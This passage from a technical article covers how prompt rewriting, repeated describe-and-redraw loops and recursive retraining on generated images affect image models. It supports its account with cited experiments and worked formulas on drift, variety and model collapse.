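Participants didn't know that a language model might change their prompts. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their CLIP similarity to the target to reduce the effect of the seed. A second measure, designed to match human judgements of similarity more closely, led to the same conclusions.

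The verbatim group's images were 0.0164 more similar to the target than those of the DALL-E 2 group, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. With rewriting, the advantage was only 0.0069. The share of the advantage that rewriting removed is therefore

$$1-\frac{0.0069}{0.0164}\approx0.58$$

or 58 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 40 to 76. This is a large share of a modest effect, about 0.11 standard deviations. The interval also looks narrow, because the rewriting group's lead over DALL-E 2 was itself only just distinguishable from zero ($p=0.042$). The direction of the effect deserves more confidence than the exact percentage.

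The verbatim group wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer than those of the DALL-E 2 group, and the longer prompts helped, so length itself was not the problem. Jahani and colleagues measured the benefit by sending the DALL-E 2 group's prompts to DALL-E 3. The better generator alone raised the similarity to the target by 0.0084, and the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 3 added another 0.0079. These people could see the target and chose details that it contained. GPT-4 rewrote prompts without seeing the target, and the researchers found irrelevant additions and small changes in meaning in its versions.

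Hidden rewriting may also have made it harder for users to learn from mistakes. If the rewriter adds lanterns that a user never mentioned, the user may try to remove them by changing unrelated words, and the next rewrite may add them again. The overall result combines any such effect with the direct damage to each prompt. Sending the verbatim group's prompts through GPT-4 would help separate the two.

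The rewriter sometimes changed prompts in the verbatim group despite instructions to leave them unchanged. If those changes also did harm, the true loss is larger than 58 per cent. But copying a target picture is an unusually strict task, because any added detail that is missing from the target can lower the score. The experiment didn't measure whether people liked the pictures, and it tested only one rewriter, from 2023, that had not been trained for this task.

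### One request, two rewrites

The gains on benchmarks and the loss in the copying experiment are compatible because a rewriter can fill in what the user left open or change what the user specified. Suppose the request is "two red umbrellas to the left of a fish stall, rain, nobody in sight". The user has specified six things: a fish stall, rain, exactly two umbrellas, the colour red, their position to the left, and no people.

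A faithful rewrite might be: "A fish stall stands in the rain on the right of the picture, with silver fish on crushed ice. To its left are two open red umbrellas. The street is deserted, and the wet ground reflects the umbrellas." This keeps all six requirements of the request. It adds the ice, the reflections and the colour of the fish, which don't conflict with any of them.

An unfaithful rewrite might be: "A bustling fish stall at dusk in heavy rain, its vendor sheltering beneath a row of crimson umbrellas, lantern light on wet cobblestones." This keeps the stall, the rain and the colour. It drops the number and position of the umbrellas, and the vendor contradicts the demand for an empty street. Even a generator that followed the rewrite perfectly would be sure to meet only three of the six demands. The image might still get a higher automatic score for beauty because of the lanterns.

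Even the faithful rewrite gets a detail wrong for a user who wants to copy a photograph of fish in wooden crates, because it adds ice. A prompt that didn't mention ice wouldn't guarantee crates, but the surface might vary from seed to seed, whereas the rewritten prompt specifies ice every time. Users could correct this if they saw the new prompt, which is a good reason to show it to them.

Intervening where the user's intent is unclear and leaving explicit instructions alone would avoid most of the damage, and Boogu-Image's rewriter follows this principle. *Qwen-Image-PE* places that rewriter among those that clarify a request while preserving its stated content and spatial layout. But it is hard to recognise what is unclear. The prompt "a market in the rain" is vague if the user wants a particular market but complete if any market will do, and a rewriter can't always tell which is the case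 without asking.

### How much a rewriter should add

*PromptSMC* (Lian, Zhao and Schön, 2026) compares instructions that give a rewriter different amounts of freedom, using a method that rewrites prompts while the images are still forming. The method generates four images at once. Every five steps in the middle of the process, it estimates what each finished image will look like, and a scoring model compares the estimates with the original request. Images with higher scores are more likely to continue, sometimes as several copies, and those with lower scores tend to be dropped.

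The sampler adds no new noise along the way, so copies with the same prompt would all turn into the same picture. A language model therefore rewrites the prompt for every copy except one. Lian and colleagues gave it one of three instructions. The minimal instruction is to rephrase the prompt without adding details. The constrained instruction is to vary only the wording and photographic presentation, without changing any objects, numbers, colours or positions. The extensive instruction is to write a more detailed and descriptive prompt that keeps the original intent. All three also prohibit inventing a setting.

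| Instruction | Average words | Duplicate prompts | GenEval score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No rewriting | 7.95 | 100% | 0.7271 |
| Minimal | 9.99 | 67.9% | 0.7313 |
| Constrained | 21.40 | 5.12% | 0.7875 |
| Extensive | 45.48 | 0.52% | 0.7583 |

Minimal rewriting hardly helped, probably because two thirds of the prompts were duplicates. The constrained version did best, although its prompts were less than half as long as the extensive ones. The test used 120 requests with four images each. Of the 480 images, 349 were correct without rewriting, 351 with minimal rewriting, 378 with constrained rewriting and 364 with extensive rewriting. The gap of 14 images between the constrained and extensive versions could easily be chance. The advantage of both over minimal rewriting is more convincing.

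Rewriting is also less risky in this method than in an ordinary service, because if a rewritten prompt leads to an extra umbrella, the program can use the scoring model to detect and drop that image. A single rewrite at the start, without this selection, raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.7214 to 0.7381. Selection alone raised it to 0.7568, and the full method raised it to 0.7899. The full method took 23 seconds per request instead of 14 and needed about 50% more memory.

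### Rewriting and variety

A rewrite can improve each picture and still make the pictures more alike. The spread of the images for a short request $s$ has two parts. One is the average spread among images that share a rewritten prompt $\ell$, and the other is the spread between the typical images of different rewritten prompts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x\mid s)=\mathbb E_\ell\big[\mathrm{Var}(x\mid\ell)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\ell\big(\mathbb E[x\mid\ell]\big)$$

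In an invented example, images made directly from the prompt "a market in the rain" have a spread of 0.10. Any single rewrite specifies the light, the awnings and the ground, so its images have a spread of only 0.06. If the service always uses the same rewrite, the total spread stays at 0.06. If it writes a new prompt each time, differences between the prompts add to the total. Prompts that describe different markets might add 0.05, for a total of 0.11. Prompts that differ only in wording, nearly all with dusk and lanterns, might add 0.01, for a total of 0.07, which is still less than without a rewriter.

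Lian and colleagues found that multiple rewrites added some variety to another search method, which branches off from partly drawn images. The average perceptual distance between images for the same request rose from 0.403 to 0.433, and the GenEval score rose from 0.7415 to 0.7613. Without rewriting, branches from the same point would have been identical, so this doesn't show that new prompts create more variety than new seeds. Selection by score had a much larger effect, reducing variety. In *PromptSMC* itself, the distance was 0.67 when scores had no influence on which images continued, and 0.24 at the standard setting.

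Other methods leave the prompt's wording unchanged. *DiverseVAR* (Park, Phunyaphibarn and colleagues, 2025) studies visual autoregressive generators, which draw a coarse version of the image first and then add finer layers. One of them, Infinity, produced such similar pictures that ten images for one prompt had an average Vendi score, a measure of variety, of 4.10. Adding random noise to the text embedding raised the score to 7.68 but lowered quality from 1.22 to 0.49 on ImageReward, an automatic score. When the generator then returned to a coarse layer and redrew the finer ones without noise, quality recovered to 1.08 and the Vendi score fell only to 6.07.

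Park and colleagues also compared their method with prompt rewriting and report that rewriting can add variation without much loss of quality, but that it changes the prompt, while their method varies the images for a fixed prompt. Rewriting also had less effect on highly detailed prompts. If a prompt already specifies the subject, light, camera and style, a rewriter that keeps these details has little left to vary. The two methods can be used together, and the rewritten prompts helped preserve image quality.

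Rewriting can vary the people in a picture as well as the scenery. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had four language models turn each request into as many as four separate prompts. For each of 14 occupations, such as flight attendant and firefighter, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew four images from the original prompt and four from the new ones. The original images showed no women for eight occupations and no men for four others. In the images from rewritten prompts, the under-represented sex was missing for seven occupations with Llama, two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude.

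When language models rewrote the prompts, the share of people who appeared non-white rose from 25.4 per cent to between 47.5 and 56.9 per cent, depending on the model. These percentages are based on roughly 60 people per condition, and vision-language models assigned most of the labels. Llama and Mistral often did less well because they added the word "diverse" to the prompt instead of describing particular people. Rewriting also made buildings more varied. Four images of an African house looked almost identical with the original prompt, but the rewritten prompts produced a wider range of architectural styles.

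More varied images are not always more accurate. Peinl defines bias as an unfair deviation from the actual population, and fewer than 3 per cent of professional firefighters in Germany are women. By this definition, one woman in a set of four images is already too many, but the only lower number is zero. A language model can also fail to vary the attribute that needs it. For "an emotional person", the generators drew mostly women, but the language models varied the emotion, age and ethnic background and did little to vary gender.

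Peinl also tested five elaborate prompts from CivitAI to see whether the language models would override the users' choices. Some of the new images departed from the prompts. The users had already decided most of what the pictures should show, so much of the added variety replaced their decisions.

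## Describing and redrawing an image repeatedly with unchanged models

A prompt rewriter works from the user's own words, but in a description loop the generator receives those words only once. Every later prompt is a description of the previous image, written by a vision-language model called the describer. One step of the loop is one image plus its description. Details disappear as the loop repeats, even though no weights change.

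### How details disappear

When a description of the rainy market leaves out the fish stall, the generator replaces it with something that often appears with markets in its training images, such as lanterns. The next description mentions the lanterns, so they become part of the next prompt.

If each step preserves a detail with probability 0.9, its chance of surviving 20 steps in a row is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. A common detail that drops out may return by chance, but a rare one probably won't.

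Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, measured such losses using GPT-4o to describe the images and DALL-E 3 to generate them. When the loop started with a single everyday thing, that thing disappeared or turned into something else within five steps in 26.4 per cent of cases, a loss of about 6 per cent per step. They also ran 400 pairs of things three times each, and 246 pairs failed to stay together throughout.

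Systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Alibaba tended to lose the same pairs, with correlations of about 0.5. Similarity in meaning or appearance explained little of this. Zhao and colleagues believe that pairs survive if they often appear together in the training data, but outsiders can't check because that data is not public. Adding a linking concept sometimes helped. It reduced failures from 74.0 to 42.7 per cent when the loop had to preserve something shown on a television screen.

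Repeated descriptions can also preserve an image's main subject while other attributes drift. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) started loops with photographs or with prompts such as "a person feeling happy". LLaVA, an open vision-language model, was instructed to describe only the person's activity or emotion. The people in the images became younger in both cases, and more of them looked female, mainly in the loops about emotions. When a description doesn't give a person's age, the generator still has to draw the person at some age, and it may consistently skew younger or older.

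Some visual details may be hard for a model to put into words. *Modal Aphasia* reports that leading models can redraw famous film artwork almost perfectly but confuse crucial details when they describe it from memory. This suggests that a model can't necessarily describe what it can draw, though describing an image in view is easier than describing one from memory.

### Why different chains end up in the same places

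The next image depends only on the latest description and on chance, so a description loop is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends on its current state and not on how it got there. Assume that there are only two kinds of image, lighthouses (A) and markets (B). A lighthouse leads to another lighthouse with a probability of 0.99, and a market turns into a lighthouse with a probability of 0.10. If $a_n$ is the share of chains showing lighthouses after $n$ steps, then

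$$a_{n+1}=0.99\,a_n+0.10\,(1-a_n)$$

The share stops changing when $a_{n+1}=a_n$, which gives $0.10/0.11$, or 0.91. If every chain starts at a market, the share of lighthouses is

$$a_n=\tfrac{10}{11}\,(1-0.89^n)$$

The probability that a chain starting from a market shows a lighthouse is 0.40 after five steps, 0.63 after ten and 0.82 after 20. Markets look fairly stable from one step to the next, since nine out of ten remain markets. Lighthouses still take over because chains leave them only a tenth as often as they leave markets.

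The long-run share of lighthouses is 0.91 whatever the starting images were, but individual chains keep switching between lighthouses and markets. Runs of lighthouses last 100 steps on average, and runs of markets last ten.

A chain's results stop depending on its starting point only if chance can move the chain from one motif to another. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026), a fixed model with no randomness turned pictures of horses into zebras and back for 200 cycles, and did the reverse with pictures of zebras. The runs tended to settle into textures or stripes that depended on the starting image. The image-text loops in this section normally start each drawing from new noise, so their chains can move between motifs.

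Psychologists had studied similar chains of people long before. In 1932, Frederic Bartlett described how stories changed as one person after another retold them from memory, becoming more like what the tellers already expected. In iterated learning, the modern version of such experiments, each person learns from examples that the previous person produced. Griffiths and Kalish worked out the mathematics in 2007. Each learner sees data $d$, chooses a hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h\mid d)$, and produces new data with probability $p(d\mid h)$. If the hypotheses in the chain already occur as often as the learners expected before seeing any data, which is the prior $p(h)$, the next learner's hypotheses have the same frequencies:

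$$\sum_h p(h)\sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h'\mid d)=\sum_d p(d)\,p(h'\mid d)=p(h')$$

The chain therefore has no further tendency to change, and under mild conditions it approaches this state from any starting point. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kalish and others that found the same drift in people. Each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. The chains reached a rising straight line within one to four learners, whatever relationship they started with.

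When iterated learning is applied to images, the description is the hypothesis and the picture is the data. If the describer and the generator were perfectly consistent with each other, the loop would eventually produce each kind of picture as often as it occurs in their shared distribution, which could be very varied and include fish stalls and bicycles as well as lighthouses. Iterated learning therefore explains why chains lose their starting point, but not why they would all end in a few motifs.

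Guidance may explain part of the narrowing, because it favours the most recognisable version of each prompt at every step. The instructions to the describer may also favour certain kinds of scene. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that real models are not ideal statistical learners. However, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites work in which other kinds of learner produced similar drift.

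### Seven hundred runs with SDXL and LLaVA

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau tested much longer loops in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, published in *Patterns* in December 2025. They connected LLaVA to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open image generator. A language model wrote the starting prompts, each a single sentence of at most 30 words. Over 2,000 trials, a search program replaced the least unusual prompts with more unusual ones, until it had 100 prompts with widely different meanings.

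SDXL drew each image at a guidance scale of 7.5. The researchers then asked LLaVA to describe the image "in vivid, artistic terms" in 50 words or fewer, and used its answer as the next prompt. They tested seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.3, which set how random LLaVA's word choice was. They used 100 starting prompts at each temperature, for a total of 700 runs of 100 steps each.

One run began with a prompt about a prime minister poring over strategy documents before a fragile peace deal. The first image showed a man in a suit against newsprint, the 34th showed a classical library, and by the 100th step the image was of a luxurious room with red sofas.

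Hintze and colleagues used sentence embeddings to measure how far each run moved from its starting prompt. The cosine distance levelled off at about 0.85 at the lowest temperatures and 0.87 at the highest. The starting prompts, which the search had made as different as possible, had an average distance of 0.90 from one another. The final descriptions therefore had little more in common with their own starting prompts than two unrelated prompts have with each other.

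Successive descriptions were about 0.13 apart at low temperatures and 0.22 apart at high ones, and these distances stopped changing after roughly 20 steps. The descriptions themselves kept changing by a steady amount. These distances don't show whether different runs ended with similar descriptions, so Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into clusters to find out.

### How alike the endpoints were

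The 700 final descriptions fell into 12 clusters, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night, palatial interiors, pastoral villages and sports scenes. When Hintze and colleagues clustered each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 clusters. They call the results "visual elevator music" and write that all runs converged to "nearly identical visuals".

Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) refers to a narrow set of generic themes, which fits the images and clusters better than the stronger claim that the images are nearly identical. A lighthouse and a football match look different, and pictures within a cluster can also differ a great deal, since one cluster combines natural landscapes with animals and another combines domestic scenes with food.

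The number 12 also depends on the method. K-means, the clustering algorithm, divides the descriptions $x_i$ into $k$ groups and places the group centres $\mu_j$ so as to minimise

$$W(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\le k}\lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

The lowest achievable $W$ generally falls as $k$ rises, because more centres can lie closer to the points. The researcher therefore plots $W$ against $k$ and looks for the "elbow", where adding clusters starts to reduce $W$ much less. An elbow can be hard to locate, and k-means returns groups even if the points form one continuous cloud.

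Hintze and colleagues take the lower count for the pooled runs, 12, as evidence that the temperatures share the same motifs. Shared motifs would explain why the pooled count is below 119, the sum for seven temperatures with about 17 clusters each, but not why it is below 17. If the descriptions at one temperature really formed 17 separate groups, adding descriptions from other temperatures couldn't make any of those groups disappear. The pooled count probably reflects a coarser division, so 12 is better treated as a rough summary than as the number of places where the loop can end.

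The labels also support this. "Formal interior spaces", "pompous interior design" and "palatial interiors" are separate clusters, but a person might well group them together. Clustering the descriptions of the first images by the same method would show how many groups a varied set produces. The Vendi score of the images at each step would measure the loss of variety without the need to choose $k$.

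The instructions may have shaped the motifs too. They didn't mention that another model would redraw the image from LLaVA's description, or ask LLaVA to keep the content the same. A request for vivid, artistic language invites mood and drama, which suit storms, cathedrals and night scenes better than paperwork. Hintze and colleagues also write of AI systems that judge their own creative outputs, but the loop has no step for judging or selecting images or descriptions. The experiment tests what happens when two models exchange images and short, atmospheric descriptions, not whether they could preserve a scene if instructed to.

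A 50-word description leaves out most of an image, and longer descriptions might slow the drift. Hintze and colleagues tried a generator that accepts up to 512 tokens but dropped the comparison because embeddings of short and long texts differ for reasons unrelated to drift.

It isn't clear how long the motifs last. The researchers ran some loops for 1,000 steps but didn't analyse them systematically. They write in *Patterns* that the image from step 100 seemed to persist, but they also mention occasional transitions. According to a press release reproduced in Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, some runs suddenly switched to another generic motif after several hundred steps.

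If chains rarely switch motifs, the mix that Hintze and colleagues found at step 100 may still depend on their starting prompts, and a longer experiment could end with a different mix. Suppose chains in the two-motif example leave lighthouses with a probability of 0.002 per step and markets with a probability of 0.003. Each image then nearly always shows the same motif as the one before, so the loop looks settled. Yet after 100 steps, $0.995^{100}$, or 61 per cent, of the initial difference from the long-run mix remains.

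### Sixteen pairs of models

Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with every combination of four generators and four describers. The generators were SDXL, SSD-1B, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Playground v2, and the describers were BakLLaVA, Moondream and two versions of LLaVA. Each of the 16 pairs ran for 100 steps from 40 of the original prompts. The final images again fell into groups of similar pictures, though the groups differed slightly from pair to pair.

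The researchers then used an analysis of variance to find out which model affected drift more. They measured drift as the distance between successive descriptions. The method divides the variation among the 640 runs into parts, and the share for each factor is its sum of squares divided by the total. For the describer this is

$$\eta^2=\frac{0.9247}{6.7782}\approx0.136$$

The describer accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variance, the generator for 0.2 per cent and their interaction for 0.8 per cent. The remaining 85 per cent was variation between runs with the same pair of models, from sources such as the starting prompt and chance.

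This measure favours the describer because it compares texts that the describer wrote. A describer that varies its phrasing more than another will show more drift even when the images stay the same. Differences in text length could add to this, since the researchers found that length affects embeddings. Comparing image embeddings would test the generators more fairly. The result also concerns only the size of each change, not the motifs that the loops reached.

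Generators can account for a small share of the variance and still lose a lot of information, because the differences between the four will be close to zero if they all lose the same large amount. In a loop with GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Conde, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared each image with the text before and after it. The average similarity was 0.46 between an image and its new description, and 0.40 between a description and the image drawn from it, so drawing seems to have lost slightly more than describing.

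### Loops with other models

Conde and colleagues started from 60 photographs, ten for each of six subjects, and ran each loop for 40 steps. GPT-4o could write up to 1,000 tokens per description, far more than LLaVA's 50 words, but the images still drifted. One loop began with a child holding a frisbee on a beach. The child disappeared by the fifth step, and the loop ended with robed figures beneath a giant mandala surrounded by planets.

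The original subject was still present in 68.3 per cent of the images at step 10, 50.0 per cent at step 20 and 40.0 per cent at the end. The net loss averaged nearly 4 per cent per step over the first ten steps and about 2 per cent after that. People, trains and apples appeared in around 80 per cent of all images in their loops, but fire hydrants appeared in only 28 per cent. Bathrooms often remained after the toilet had disappeared.

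Conde and colleagues conclude that the loop moves away from its starting point without converging. On average, images from different loops did not become more alike over the 40 steps, and neither did their descriptions. This may still be compatible with the findings of Hintze and colleagues, because average similarity is a weak test for a dozen shared motifs. On Conde and colleagues' scale, two nearly identical bathrooms scored 0.51 and two unrelated images 0.20. If every loop ended in one of 12 equally common motifs, only about one pair of loops in 12 would match, and the average would rise from 0.20 to about 0.23. The result does rule out one style taking over every picture.

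They also looked for temporary stability, defined as at least four successive comparisons with above-median similarity. The average loop had 1.73 such spells, lasting 6.2 steps. If each of the 39 comparisons had an even, independent chance of being above the median, a loop would average about 1.2 spells of five steps each. The loops were therefore only somewhat more stable than expected by chance. DALL-E 3's built-in prompt rewriting may have added to the drift.

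*Mimesis and Machinic Agency* (Negueruela del Castillo, Neri and Ballesteros Zapata, 2024) describes an earlier loop that paired Stable Diffusion 1.5 with CLIP Interrogator, which describes images in the kind of keywords people use in prompts. Here too, some runs settled on a theme while others kept moving between ideas. Pictures of skyscrapers tended to become views over whole cities, and colonnades often appeared just before the images shifted to indoor scenes.

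Drift isn't always a mistake. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a loop that started with the words "a happy day" and moved from a wedding photo shoot to a walk in a garden, with every image fitting the original words. In the same paper, loops that started from an image stayed closer to it, even over 20 cycles. But these are a few examples, and in the experiment by Conde and colleagues, loops that started from photographs did not stay close to them.

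Text-only loops also drift. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of language models for 50 steps, using six models, three tasks and 20 starting texts. With two Llama 3 models, the texts split into two groups, one more positive in tone than the other. With the other models, they formed a single group. The result of a chain therefore depends on the model, even without images.

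The choice of models also affects how fast an image-text loop drifts. Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *The Telephone Game*, compared seven systems and fitted a curve to the similarity $y$ between the starting point and the result after $g$ steps:

$$y=\alpha g^{-\beta}+\gamma$$

A larger $\beta$ means faster loss. For loops that started with text, $\beta$ was 0.054 for BAGEL, an open model that both describes and draws, and 0.137 for LLaVA with SDXL, the highest of the seven. At $g=20$, the curves give similarities of 0.52 for BAGEL and 0.38 for LLaVA with SDXL. Hintze and colleagues used a pair much like LLaVA with SDXL in their main experiment. LLaVA with SDXL did better when the test counted only whether the requested objects were present, so some of its loss was in the wider scene.

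In most of the seven systems, positions and the colours of particular objects deteriorated quickly. Numbers were typically lost when a description replaced them with a vague word, such as "some dogs" for "three dogs", and the generator then drew an arbitrary number. In one loop, a suitcase beside a banana vanished after five steps, and the single banana became many.

### Keeping the original in view

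In an ordinary description loop, nothing after the first step can restore information about the original request. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) analyses chains in which each learner also makes new observations of what is being learned. Their performance depends on how much information each learner passes on and how relevant that information is. If very little is passed on, extra time doesn't help. A describer that is given the original image at every step also has a new observation each time, so it can restore a detail that an earlier description left out.

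Research on language suggests that purpose also affects what survives repeated copying. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, chains of learners who only copy a language simplify it until it can express very little, but the language stays expressive if they also have to communicate with it.

*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop whose goal was to reproduce a target image. On each turn, the describer saw the target and the generator's latest attempt, and wrote instructions for correcting it. The generator received its previous image and all the instructions so far, but not the target. Each game ended when the describer accepted the image, or after ten turns. The describers were GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, and the generators were GPT-Image-1.5 and an image model from Google's Gemini 3.1 family. The 140 targets included simple shapes,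 charts, geometric diagrams and photographs.

The describer most influenced how closely the final image matched the target. The generator determined whether further corrections improved the image or made it worse, so access to the original doesn't guarantee progress. Stronger describers corrected positions, numbers and structure, while weaker ones focused on surface features and tended to stop after a few turns. Longer descriptions produced better images overall but left less to correct.

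The scores are uncertain. When GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged whether the last image was closer to the target than the first, they agreed in only 62 per cent of cases. The best automatic judge showed only slight to fair agreement with human raters, who were also authors of the paper.

Unlike the experiment by Hintze and colleagues, this one used newer models, showed the describer the target, asked for corrections and let the generator keep its previous image. To find out which of these changes matters, researchers could run the same 2026 models from the same starting images under four conditions: with the original instruction to be vivid and artistic, with an instruction to preserve the content, with the target in view, and with both the target and the previous image available.

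## Why repeated training on generated images degrades a model

A new prompt can undo the drift of a description loop, but a model retrained on generated images can't learn what those images lack unless the training set also includes real images that show it. How fast a model deteriorates depends on the kind of error each round of training adds and how much real data stays in the training set.

### Where the errors come from

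Even a model that reproduced the proportions in its training data exactly would lose rare subjects, because each round trains on a limited sample. Suppose that one picture in 10,000 shows a flooded night market and that each round uses 30,000 images. The first sample contains three such pictures on average, but has about a 5 per cent chance ($e^{-3}$) of containing none. Over later rounds, the number drifts up and down until it reaches zero, and then it stays there. The chance that it reaches zero within ten rounds is about 60 per cent.

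A model can also degrade because it fits its training images imperfectly, and more images don't solve this. Suppose market pictures are either bright or dark, and a very simple model can only represent brightness as a single bell curve. It centres the curve between the two groups and produces mostly pictures of medium brightness. The next model can fit those pictures well, so most of the damage from this error occurs in the first round. Neural networks are far more flexible, but their size and training time are still limited, so they can also fit imperfectly.

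Sampling also adds errors, because a diffusion model generates an image in a limited number of steps and the sampler usually stops slightly before it has removed all the noise.

Guidance deliberately biases the images a model generates, and this bias compounds when each new model is trained on the last one's images. In the invented rainy-market example from earlier, 60 per cent of the images were daytime scenes, 30 per cent dusk and 10 per cent covered halls. If guidance squared these shares and rescaled them to total 100 per cent, the next model's training images would be 78 per cent daytime scenes, 20 per cent dusk and 2 per cent covered halls. If that model used the same guidance, the shares for its successor would be 94, 6 and less than 0.1 per cent.

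Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, saw a similar loss with handwritten digits. In the eighth round, guided images were clearer than unguided ones and had a better FID (66.2 against 74.4). But even at a modest guidance scale, digits of the same class soon became almost identical.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The effect of finite samples is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian, or normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In each round, a program draws $n$ numbers $x_i$ from the current curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. These are the sample's average $\bar x$ and

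$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance tends to be too small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2-n(\bar x-\mu)^2$$

On average, the first sum on the right is $n\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ numbers has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the last term is $\sigma^2$ on average. This gives

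$$\mathbb E[\hat\sigma^2]=\frac{n\sigma^2-\sigma^2}{n}=\left(1-\frac1n\right)\sigma^2$$

The next round starts from the fitted curve and loses the same fraction again, so after $t$ rounds the expected share of the original variance is $(1-1/n)^t$. After 100 rounds, this share is 37 per cent with $n=100$ and 90 per cent with $n=1{,}000$.

The curve also moves. After 100 rounds with $n=100$, the expected squared distance between the fitted mean and the original mean is 63 per cent of the original variance, which equals the expected loss in variance. Each run therefore tends to end with a narrow curve in a different place.

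A typical run loses more variance than the average across runs. The changes from each round multiply, so a rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original variance. With $n=100$, about half the runs keep less than 13 per cent of their variance after 100 rounds, and a few runs that keep much more raise the average to 37 per cent.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the variance estimate correct on average but doesn't prevent the collapse. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) used this correction, and the variance still shrank towards zero when each round replaced all the data. With $n=100$, a typical run would keep about 36 per cent of its original variance after 100 rounds.

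Image models usually learn from far more than 100 examples. With 32,768 samples per round, the formula gives an expected loss of 0.3 per cent of the variance after 100 rounds. The loss of variance from finite sampling can therefore hardly explain why image models deteriorate within ten rounds.

### What fresh data changes

A simple recursion shows the effect of adding real images in every round. Let $e_t$ be the model's error after $t$ rounds, $a$ the share of fresh data in each training set, and $c$ the error that each round adds. The old error can enter the next model only through the generated images, which make up $1-a$ of the data:

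$$e_{t+1}=(1-a)\,e_t+c$$

The error $e$ stops growing when fresh data removes as much error as each round adds, which happens when $ae=c$. The limit is therefore $c/a$. With 10 per cent fresh data, this is ten times the error added in a single round, and with 50 per cent it is twice that error. The error can approach the limit slowly. Starting from zero with $a=0.1$, it is $6.5c$ after ten rounds and $8.8c$ after 20. Without fresh data, the error grows by $c$ every round and has no limit.

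The factor $1/a$ is also the average number of models that content passes through between a real image and the latest model's output. If half of each training set is fresh real images ($a = 1/2$), half of the latest model's output has passed through one model, a quarter through two, an eighth through three, and so on, which gives an average of two.

The recursion assumes that every round repeats the same error. If the errors of different rounds are unrelated, they partly cancel, and it is their squares that add up:

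$$e_{t+1}^2=(1-a)^2e_t^2+c^2$$

The limit is then only $2.3c$ for $a=0.1$ and $1.2c$ for $a=0.5$. A bias that every model shares, such as strong guidance, can therefore do much more damage in the long run than random errors of the same size.

### Theorems for diffusion models

Real diffusion models don't have a single error $e_t$, but mathematicians have proved related results for them. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, study a loop in which every training set contains a share $a$ of fresh data. The rest comes from the current model, and no label tells the two apart. They measure the distance between the model's distribution $\hat p$ and the real one $p$ by the chi-squared divergence

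$$D=\int\left(\frac{\hat p(x)}{p(x)}-1\right)^2p(x)\,dx$$

If the model produces a kind of image half as often as it occurs in reality, the squared term for that kind is 0.25. Adding fresh data multiplies the difference inside the brackets by $1-a$, so it multiplies $D$ by $(1-a)^2$.

Each round also adds a new error. Let $\varepsilon_k^2$ be the squared error of the network in round $k$, added up over all the noise levels that an image passes through. If these errors are small, and part of each remains visible in the finished images, the divergence that one round adds is proportional to $\varepsilon_k^2$, up to constant factors. After $N$ rounds, the total satisfies

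$$D_N+C\asymp\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1-a)^{2(N-1-k)}\,\varepsilon_k^2$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\asymp$ means that neither side exceeds a fixed multiple of the other. With 10 per cent fresh data, an error from ten rounds ago still has 12 per cent of its original weight. With 50 per cent, it has about a millionth.

The theorem requires the squared errors to add up to a finite total over infinitely many rounds. A model that makes the same small error every round doesn't meet this condition. For that case, Khelifa and colleagues prove only that the divergence can't shrink to zero. They also assume that most of the error doesn't come from a few unusual drawing paths, and that the training mix doesn't put too much weight on images that are extremely rare in reality. Their analysis leaves out the errors from drawing in a limited number of steps and from starting with pure noise.

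A test of the theory used a mixture of five Gaussians in ten dimensions. With 10 per cent fresh data, the samples had spread out by the 20th round, but with 90 per cent they remained stable. A retraining loop can thus damage a distribution by widening it as well as by narrowing it.

In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), the same three researchers ask where such a loop ends. They start with an ideal model that makes only one error, stopping at a small noise level $t_0$ instead of at zero. Samplers do this because the network's predictions become unstable as the noise disappears. Each pass through the model then has a fixed effect, written $U_{t_0}$. It multiplies the image values by $e^{-t_0/2}$ and adds noise with variance $1-e^{-t_0}$. The loop approaches a single limiting distribution:

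$$p_\infty=a\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-a)^k\,U_{(k+1)t_0}(p)$$

The limit is a mixture of copies of the real distribution that have passed through the model once, twice, three times and so on. With $a=0.5$, their weights are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. The limit approaches pure noise as the share of fresh data approaches zero, and it approaches the real data as $t_0$ approaches zero. Whenever $t_0$ is above zero and the share of fresh data is below one, the limit differs from the real data, unless that data is itself pure noise.

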